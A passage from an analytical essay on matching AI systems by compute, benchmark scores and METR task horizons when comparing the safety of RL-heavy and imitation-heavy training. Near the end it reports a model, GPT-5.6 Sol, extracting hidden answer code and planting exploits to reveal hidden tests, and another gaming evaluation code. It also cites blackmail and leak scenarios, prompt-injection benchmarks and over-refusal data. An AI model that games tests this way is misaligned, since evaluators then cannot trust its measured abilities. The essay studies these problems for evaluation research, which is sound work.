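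At the other extreme, some training uses too little compute to affect the match. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the original model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. Erben and colleagues note that methods that use this little compute can still change specific capabilities considerably. Safety training can use equally little, so two systems can match almost exactly on compute even if one had much more safety training than the other.

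Training compute also leaves out the operations a system performs when it is used. RL-heavy systems often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes 2*N* operations per token. Their capability depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

### How equal compute can create or hide a difference

At equal training compute, the approach that uses compute more efficiently produces a more capable system, which has more opportunity to do harm. If task horizon is the right measure of capability, this is why R2 looks worse than P2, and matching on compute favours imitation because RL is more efficient. The +0.5 difference still matters to a developer with a fixed budget, but it isn't evidence that RL makes systems more inclined to behave badly.

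Inefficiency can hide an approach's bad habits in the same way. Suppose a third approach needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach P1's capability and teaches habits that add 0.8 unsafe actions at any level of capability. Its system takes 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 unsafe actions, compared with P2's 3.0, so it looks slightly safer at equal compute. Its developer would probably have to train it with more compute before anyone wanted to use it, and by the time it was as capable as P2, it would take 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 unsafe actions.

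### Systems trained a year apart

The same amount of compute produces a more capable system each year, as developers improve their algorithms and data. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to measure this. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012.

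Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar estimate for language models. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related that score to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *g* × ln *F* + *b*.

Here *g* is the capability gained from more compute, and *b* is the efficiency of the training method. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that share a training recipe but differ in size. They had enough data for three families, each with four models from Meta's LLaMA series, and the average *g* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

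The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Much of the uncertainty comes from *g*, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give *g* = 0.20 and a rate of about 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20×. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

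*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports faster progress. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached it. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. After considering other evidence, the author estimated 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

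Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use earlier models to write training data. Ho and colleagues excluded models that learned from a teacher model, since the teacher's compute would distort the relationship they wanted to measure. The MIRI analysis finds no good reason to exclude them, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

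As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasoned at much greater length, which made it more expensive to run despite its smaller size and offset part of the apparent saving in training.

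A commenter objected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving MIRI's result. The author removed both and still got 44× and 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's doubts about the method are harder to dismiss, since the rates for individual capability levels range from about 2× to about 30,000×, and the author accepted that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress. The finding that catch-up is faster than 3× a year therefore seems much more reliable than any particular estimate.

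Even the lower estimates pose a serious problem for matching systems of different ages on compute. The table below applies several rates to the running example, assuming a year's progress affects unsafe actions in the same way as an equivalent increase in compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Extra unsafe actions in a system trained a year later | Gap in training dates that would produce +0.5 |
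|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.8 | 7.6 months |
| 6× | 1.3 | 4.6 months |
| 16× | 2.0 | 3.0 months |
| 60× | 3.0 | 2.0 months |

At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the whole difference between R2 and P2 could arise because the RL-heavy system is five months newer. RL-heavy systems will often be newer in practice, because large-scale RL for reasoning came into use only in late 2024.

It is better to compare systems that developers trained at about the same time. Subtracting a year's progress from the newer system wouldn't fix the problem, because RL is part of that progress. Every model that advanced Ho and colleagues' capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the subtraction would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gains might come from better data. If so, a newer system has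 probably learned from different text, which could change its behaviour at any level of capability.

### Effective compute

Researchers often deal with differences in efficiency by using *effective compute*, the amount of compute a reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. If the reference method has efficiency *b*₀, the equation for *C* gives

*F*ₑ = *F* × exp((*b* − *b*₀) / *g*).

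Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *g* × ln *F*ₑ + *b*₀ = *C*. Two systems with the same effective compute must therefore have the same capability score. Matching on effective compute is the same as matching on capability, with the score converted into FLOP, so this comparison no longer estimates the total effect.

The conversion also depends on which capability the researcher measures. With the imitation-heavy approach as the reference, R2's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on benchmarks (halfway between P2 and P3 on a log scale), 16 × 10²⁵ on task horizon and 2 × 10²⁵ on paid work. Matching on these three figures gives differences of 0, −0.5 and +1.0, the same as matching on the underlying scores.

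*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated that, even within one benchmark, Hernandez and Brown's estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether they chose an easy or a hard performance threshold. An early method can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute than a later one, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard threshold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* avoids benchmarks by defining effective model size and effective data in terms of training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This works well for comparing imitation methods with each other but poorly for comparing imitation with RL, because RL trains a model to succeed at tasks and may do little to improve its prediction of ordinary text.

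### The missing figures for closed models

Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. It estimates, very roughly, that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance.

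That conclusion covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A researcher could therefore find that GPT-5, the more RL-heavy model, used either less or more compute than GPT-4.5, depending on whether experiments are counted. They should be counted if the comparison is meant to help a developer decide how to spend a fixed budget.

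Both conclusions rest on outside estimates, which can be very imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low figures give 3.6 million chip-days and the high ones 16.5 million, a factor of 4.6, although chip count and duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. Other estimates are themselves based on capability. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from benchmark scores, so matching on it partly means matching on capability.

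A brief search in October turned up only one public estimate of training compute for closed frontier models released in 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* infers from the available chips a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic. This is closer to an estimate of how much compute a developer could have used than of how much it did use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of whole companies, not how much went into any one model.

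Without better compute figures, outsiders can't credibly match these models on training compute, so they can't estimate the total effect of the training approaches. If a figure is wrong by a factor of four, the result in the running example changes by 1.0, twice the difference in question. Developers can make the comparison internally. The European Commission may be able to as well, since providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify it, and it expects them to document their compute estimates.

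Everyone else has to use open models with published parameter and token counts, or train small models under both approaches. Results from small models may not hold for frontier models. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, but they warn that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹ and say they lack the data to check. A researcher using small models should therefore repeat the matched comparison at several levels of compute to see whether the safety difference grows or shrinks.

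## Matching on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Benchmark scores are the easiest measure of capability to match on, because developers and independent testers publish them even for closed systems whose training compute is secret. In the running example, matching on benchmark scores made the safety difference zero, but that result depends on a score of 65 reflecting the same ability in R2 and its imitation-heavy counterpart.

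### One benchmark or a composite index

A researcher who matches on a single benchmark knows what the systems are equal at. If the harm would come from an agent that edits code, a coding benchmark is a sensible choice, and the researcher can run it on both systems under the same conditions. But one benchmark covers a limited range of ability. As the post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty distinguishes well between systems near that level and poorly between all others. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, few fall at any one level, so the results at each level are noisy.

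A *composite index* is one capability score estimated from many benchmarks together. *Safetywashing* built one in 2024 with principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction in which a set of scores varies most. The calculation starts from a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. Rescaling every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 stops benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. The next step is to find the weights that make the weighted sum of a model's rescaled scores vary as much as possible across the models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. That weighted sum is the first principal component, and it serves as the capability score:

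*K* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

Here *z*₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. The combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not yet had chat training, it accounted for 78.3%.

*Safetywashing* then compared the capability score with safety benchmarks, including two that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two tests tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. If a researcher used MT-Bench as the safety outcome, matching on capability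 would remove most of what the benchmark measures.

The principal component has practical drawbacks as a matching variable. In its basic form, it requires a score for every model on every benchmark, but few systems released several years apart have scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Its values also depend on which models are in the table.

The latent-ability model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the need for a complete table. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

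score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, ignoring any missing scores.

The data don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues originally set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It uses Bayesian estimation, which gives every other model a score and a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

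For example, Epoch AI puts ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) at the same difficulty, 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If one system scores 39% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, solving the equation for *C* gives about 140 for the first and 150 for the second. The index can therefore compare systems that have no benchmark in common.

There is some evidence that a composite score reflects broad ability better than its component benchmarks do. In a linear fit by Ho and colleagues, their composite capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task horizon. The median was 62% across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same fit.

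But the index weights benchmarks by how much they reveal about general capability, which may have little to do with the harm under study. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The scores they collected from outside sources generally came from different harnesses, so some differences in the index reflect the test conditions. The list of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index now included seven new ones. Each refit can shift a model's score slightly even if nobody has retested the model. A researcher should therefore take all the scores in a comparison from one version of the index and name that version in the results.

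### How equal totals hide unequal profiles

Suppose the benchmark in the running example averages two halves, one testing knowledge and the other testing multi-step tasks. Each P system scores the same on both halves. R2 scores 60 on knowledge and 70 on multi-step tasks, which average to 65, so it equals P2 on knowledge and P3 on multi-step tasks. Matching on knowledge gives a safety difference of 3.5 − 3.0 = +0.5, and matching on multi-step tasks gives 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5. The zero difference at 65 points is the average of these two results.

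If the unsafe actions occur during long tasks, such as an agent deleting files halfway through, the multi-step half is the relevant one and the RL-heavy approach is safer. If the harm comes from a system telling a user something dangerous, knowledge may matter more.

Real models also have unequal profiles. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the fitted equation's predictions. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A separate principal component analysis of nearly the same data found a second component that combines strong coding with weak vision and maths, which its author called "Claudiness". Two systems can have the same index score and lie at opposite ends of this component.

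Epoch AI also publishes indices for single domains. The calculation, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. A researcher studying agents could match on the agentic score alone, though it will usually be less precise because fewer benchmarks contribute to it.

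Even an index built from many benchmarks can miss a skill that agents need. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) tests how well models divide a limited budget among several problems. Each contest contains six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning that share one allowance of tokens or actions. The allowance is 20% or 80% of what the model uses without a limit. Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best average score the model could have reached by dividing the same budget well. The *gap ratio* is the share of that score that the model failed to achieve in the contest.

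The Epoch index didn't predict the gap ratio. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, averaging the difference in gap ratio over 12 test conditions. The average difference was 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points in the four pairs within 3 index points of each other and 12.0 to 19.2 in the six pairs more than 4 points apart, so models with similar index scores didn't have more similar gap ratios. In one mathematics condition, the gap ratio was 44% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest index score, and 4% for Qwen3.7-Max, which ranked in the middle.

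Ten pairs from a handful of frontier models are a small sample, and a wider range of capability might reveal a relationship. Setting the allowance relative to each model's normal usage also penalises models that write little. At the 20% level, an equal share of GPT-5.5's budget came to 38 tokens per mathematics problem, which leaves almost no room for planning. Still, any long job requires budgeting, and systems matched on the index evidently can differ in how well they do it. A researcher who matches agents on a composite should check the pair on at least one multi-step test.

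### An exam score, agent performance and safety

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined how much a composite exam score reveals about a model's behaviour. The composite averages standardised scores on 500 questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The paper compared this composite with success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer over several turns. Each model also made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Its safety score was the share of decisions in which it did neither.

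The composite had a rank correlation of +0.60 with task success across 20 models, and a correlation of −0.44 with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios across 21 models. Models that did better in exams therefore tended to be better agents and to behave less safely. The −0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. The evidence that the two correlations differ is stronger. On the 20 models with both results, the difference was 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

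On the expanded panel of 40 models, the correlation with safety was only −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. The interval for the change from the first estimate includes zero, so the newer models may really differ, or the first estimate may have been too large by chance. The audit also didn't repeat the customer-service tasks on the new models, so the contrast with task success is untested on the larger panel.

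For matching, differences in safety between models with similar composite scores matter more than the overall correlation. Three models scored about 0.8 on the composite. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Pairing o3-mini with DeepSeek-V3 would show a safety difference of 80 percentage points, compared with 29 for Grok-4.3. Neither difference can be attributed to training approach alone, because each model comes from a different developer.

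The correlation between capability and safety varies widely from developer to developer, even in sign. More capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59), and less safe at Alibaba's Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). These figures are rough because each is based on only four to eight models.

The audit also found a correlation that disappeared with more data. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. At 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When seven models were drawn at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many comparisons of training approaches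 will have fewer than seven systems on each side.

MMLU and GPQA don't test tool use or planning, so models with equal composites may differ in agentic ability. Each model ran once per benchmark, and the blackmail and leaking halves of the scenario test agreed only moderately (0.70). The researchers planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results. After adjusting for the composite, they found no link between the agent-safety benchmarks and task success, but with about 19 models they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6. The audit is observational, so it doesn't establish that capability, or anything a developer did, caused the safety differences.

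### Leaked questions, targeted training and saturation

Benchmark questions often circulate online, and a system trained on them can score well by recalling the answers. This is data contamination, a separate problem from criterion contamination. Data contamination biases a match when it affects one approach more than the other. Suppose leaked questions add 4 points to every P system's score and nothing to the R systems'. Without the leak, P2 and P3 would score 56 and 66. R2's 65 points would then match an imitation-heavy system that takes 3.9 unsafe actions, and the difference would be −0.4 instead of zero.

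The most direct check for leaked questions is to test the systems on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the P systems score 4 points lower on the new questions and the R systems don't, the leak is probably on the P side. An index can also provide a hint, because a contaminated system should score higher on the leaked benchmark than the fitted equation predicts. Specialisation produces the same pattern, as with Claude on SWE-bench Verified, so a surprisingly high score is only a reason to investigate.

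Question-by-question results allow another check. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies an equation much like the Epoch index's to individual questions. Once each question has a difficulty and a slope, a *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is for its estimated level. A model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal.

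Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They chose a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, 97% when it applied only to prompts with a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every question. They didn't test leaked answers, but a leak of some questions should also make the pattern odd, while a leak of the whole benchmark would mostly look like higher ability.

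Developers can also train a system for a benchmark without using its questions. RL works well on problems whose answers a program can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems, so an RL-heavy system is more likely to have trained on similar ones. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If one approach's models are open more often than the other's, that difference also affects a match on benchmark scores.

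New questions wouldn't reveal targeted training, because the practice carries over to them. A system that has practised maths really is better at maths, but its maths score is a poorer guide to its other abilities than the same score from a system without the practice. RL-heavy systems would therefore do better than the index predicts on the practised types of problem and worse on the rest, while imitation-heavy systems wouldn't show this pattern. The researcher can re-estimate the index without the benchmarks that test the practised types and check whether the matched pair still has the same score.

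Saturation occurs when systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Under the index equation, with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, scores of 49% and 51% correspond to capabilities 0.4 index points apart, while scores of 96% and 98% correspond to capabilities 3.4 points apart. When the index was new, Epoch AI found that 5 index points roughly matched a doubling of task horizon, so a difference of two percentage points near the top of the benchmark could correspond to about two-thirds of a doubling. In the running example, that difference corresponds to about 0.7 unsafe actions.

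Scores on a saturated benchmark understate the more capable system's ability, so it gets matched with a weaker counterpart. If unsafe actions increase with capability, the stronger approach will look less safe than it is. A sign of saturation is scores bunching together near the top of both ladders even though training compute quadruples at each step. The ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain errors. Systems that tie on a saturated benchmark will score differently on a harder one, so the simplest remedy is to match on a benchmark where both score near the middle of the range.

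### Harm benchmarks that count failure as safety

Some safety benchmarks measure how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and count an attempt that fails as safe. A system can then look safe because it is incompetent. Let *r* be the share of harmful tasks that an agent refuses and *q* the share of its attempts that succeed. The safety score is then

1 − (1 − *r*) × *q*.

Suppose an imitation-heavy and an RL-heavy system have the same score on a knowledge benchmark and refuse harmful tasks equally often, but the RL-heavy system is better at multi-step work.

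*Invented data*

| Result per 100 harmful tasks | Imitation-heavy | RL-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 50 |
| Attempted and failed | 30 | 10 |
| Completed | 20 | 40 |
| Safety score | 80 | 60 |

Matching on benchmark scores would show a 20-point disadvantage for the RL-heavy approach, although both systems are equally likely to attempt harm. Completed harm is a reasonable outcome to measure for a buyer who wants to know how much damage a system might do today. It is a poor measure of the tendencies that an approach produces, because a more capable successor may succeed where this system failed.

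AgentHarm works this way, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* points out. Its score is based on how many grading criteria the agent satisfies, and refusals don't enter it separately. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest GPQA score. But Mistral-Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA score, was among the least safe, so weak models don't always get good safety scores. Across 19 models, AgentHarm's safety score had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate measure of how often they refused, so refusals seem to explain a good part of the score but not all of it.

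Unusable output causes the same problem. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the information its tools return. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting the invalid responses as safe raises its resistance rate to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks lowers it to 12%. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 300 valid responses, so its resistance rate is 87% however invalid responses are counted. More capable models generally gave more valid responses (a correlation of +0.55), so counting invalid ones as safe favours weak models.

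If failures are inflating a safety score, the score will rise as capability falls while the refusal rate stays about the same. Researchers can check this by recording refusals, failed attempts, completed harm and unusable output separately for each system.

Refusals aren't a complete measure of safety either, because a system can also refuse harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's position on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among them. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They called the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, with absolute correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

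The eight benchmarks include no test of general capability, so this analysis doesn't show how much each factor depends on it. A researcher could add capability questions to the analysis and see which safety benchmarks group with them. Those benchmarks would need the most care as outcomes in a capability-matched comparison. The separate factors are also a reason to report several safety outcomes instead of an average. If an RL-heavy system refused fewer requests of every kind, it would look less safe on HarmBench and better on OR-Bench-Hard, and an average of the two could show no difference.

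## Matching on task horizon

Matching R2 with P3, which both have a two-hour horizon, made the RL-heavy approach look safer by 0.5 unsafe actions per 100 tasks. Most published horizons come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours are those a skilled person would need, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent works.

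The main reason to match on task horizon is that some harms require an agent to complete a long task. To break into a company's network, an agent has to find a weakness, exploit it, work out what it can now reach and recover when a step fails. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

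METR chooses tasks that call for this kind of persistence. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Horizon is a poor matching variable for harms that a model can cause in a single reply, such as giving a user instructions for making a poison.

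### How METR estimates a horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to finish it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, it normally uses an expert's estimate. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR then runs the model on every task several times and marks each run pass or fail.

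The last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because a task of that length makes the exponent zero and *p* one half. The slope, *β*, determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. (METR's version uses natural logarithms, which changes only the units of *β*.) A system with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 per doubling should complete 73% of 2-hour tasks and 27% of 8-hour tasks. Fitting finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones.

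Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t*ₚ = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *β*).

For 80%, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.39 / *β*).

### Equal 50% horizons with unequal reliability

Two systems can have the same 50% horizon of 4 hours but different 80% horizons. With a slope of 1 per doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours, and with a slope of 0.5 it is about 35 minutes. The system with the flatter curve is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. It should complete 27% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 12% for the steeper one.

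Real curves can be even flatter. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These are 3.4 doublings apart, which implies a slope of about 0.4. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would have been about 1 hour 50 minutes.

The choice of success rate can reverse a safety comparison. Suppose the P systems have a slope of 1 and R2 has a slope of 0.5. R2 and P3 have the same 50% horizon, but R2's 80% horizon is 18 minutes, while P2's is 23 minutes and P3's is 46. Matching at 80% therefore pairs R2 with a system slightly weaker than P2, and that system takes about 2.6 unsafe actions per 100 tasks. The difference between R2 and its counterpart changes from −0.5 to +0.9 unsafe actions per 100 tasks.

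In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% bar has no bearing on reliable performance. This is a good objection for buyers, who wouldn't give an agent jobs that it fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to the work it will actually do. The objection is weaker for harms that someone can attempt repeatedly. An agent that breaks into a network on half its attempts is very capable, so a 50% horizon, or even a lower one, may be the right matching variable for such harms. Horizons at much higher success rates aren't available. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

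Before switching to 80%, a researcher should check that the two slopes differ. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, and estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. If the systems have the same true slope, matching at 50% and at 80% gives the same pairs, and any disagreement between the matches comes from measurement error.

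Failures on trivial tasks are one source of that error. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. The March post tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change could only improve the results, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A training approach that produces careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore gain 0.4 of a doubling in its 50% horizon and be matched with a stronger model.

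The 80% horizon also tends to fall where human time tells us least about difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems with a curve that doesn't assume difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. A system that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 (27 minutes), R2 (18 minutes) and P2 (23 minutes) are all in the flat region, where two systems may be almost equally capable even if one's horizon is twice the other's.

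### When cheating decides the match

Horizon tests are especially prone to criterion contamination because one act of cheating can change both the capability score and the safety outcome. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored the runs in which it cheated. METR evaluated the model in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

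| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Closest partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but probably too weak |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – | None |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* made the first of these pairings, describing Sol as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. All three models were trained with a mix of imitation and RL, so the pairings illustrate the scoring rule but don't compare the two approaches. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

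If unsafe actions increase with capability, counting cheating as failure makes the approach that cheats more look worse, because it is matched to a weaker partner. Counting cheating as success does the reverse. Suppose R2's horizon is 1.4 hours if cheating counts as failure and 2.8 hours if it counts as success. At 1.4 hours, the safety difference is zero, as in the earlier example. At 2.8 hours, if we extend the P line slightly beyond P3, R2's counterpart takes 4.5 unsafe actions per 100 tasks. The difference is then −1.0, so the RL-heavy approach looks safer. For Sol, going from 11.3 to 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, which would change the result by 4.6 unsafe actions per 100 tasks at the P ladder's slope.

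The size of the rule's effect varies between models, so it won't cancel out when both systems cheat. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article and so a weak source, Smith gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The difference is about 1.2 doublings, roughly a quarter of Sol's shift.

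The researcher wants to know whether the system could have done the task honestly. If a model cheated because it was stuck, it would have failed anyway, so the failure rule scores that run correctly. But the rule understates the capability of a model that could have done the work and cheated because it found a quicker route. The honest horizon should usually lie between the two estimates. If the safety difference has the same sign at both ends, reporting the range is enough.

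Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. But models may well cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve. For Sol, the exclusions also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. That seems reasonable for a risk assessment, but a researcher who settles on a horizon this way is partly matching on benchmarks.

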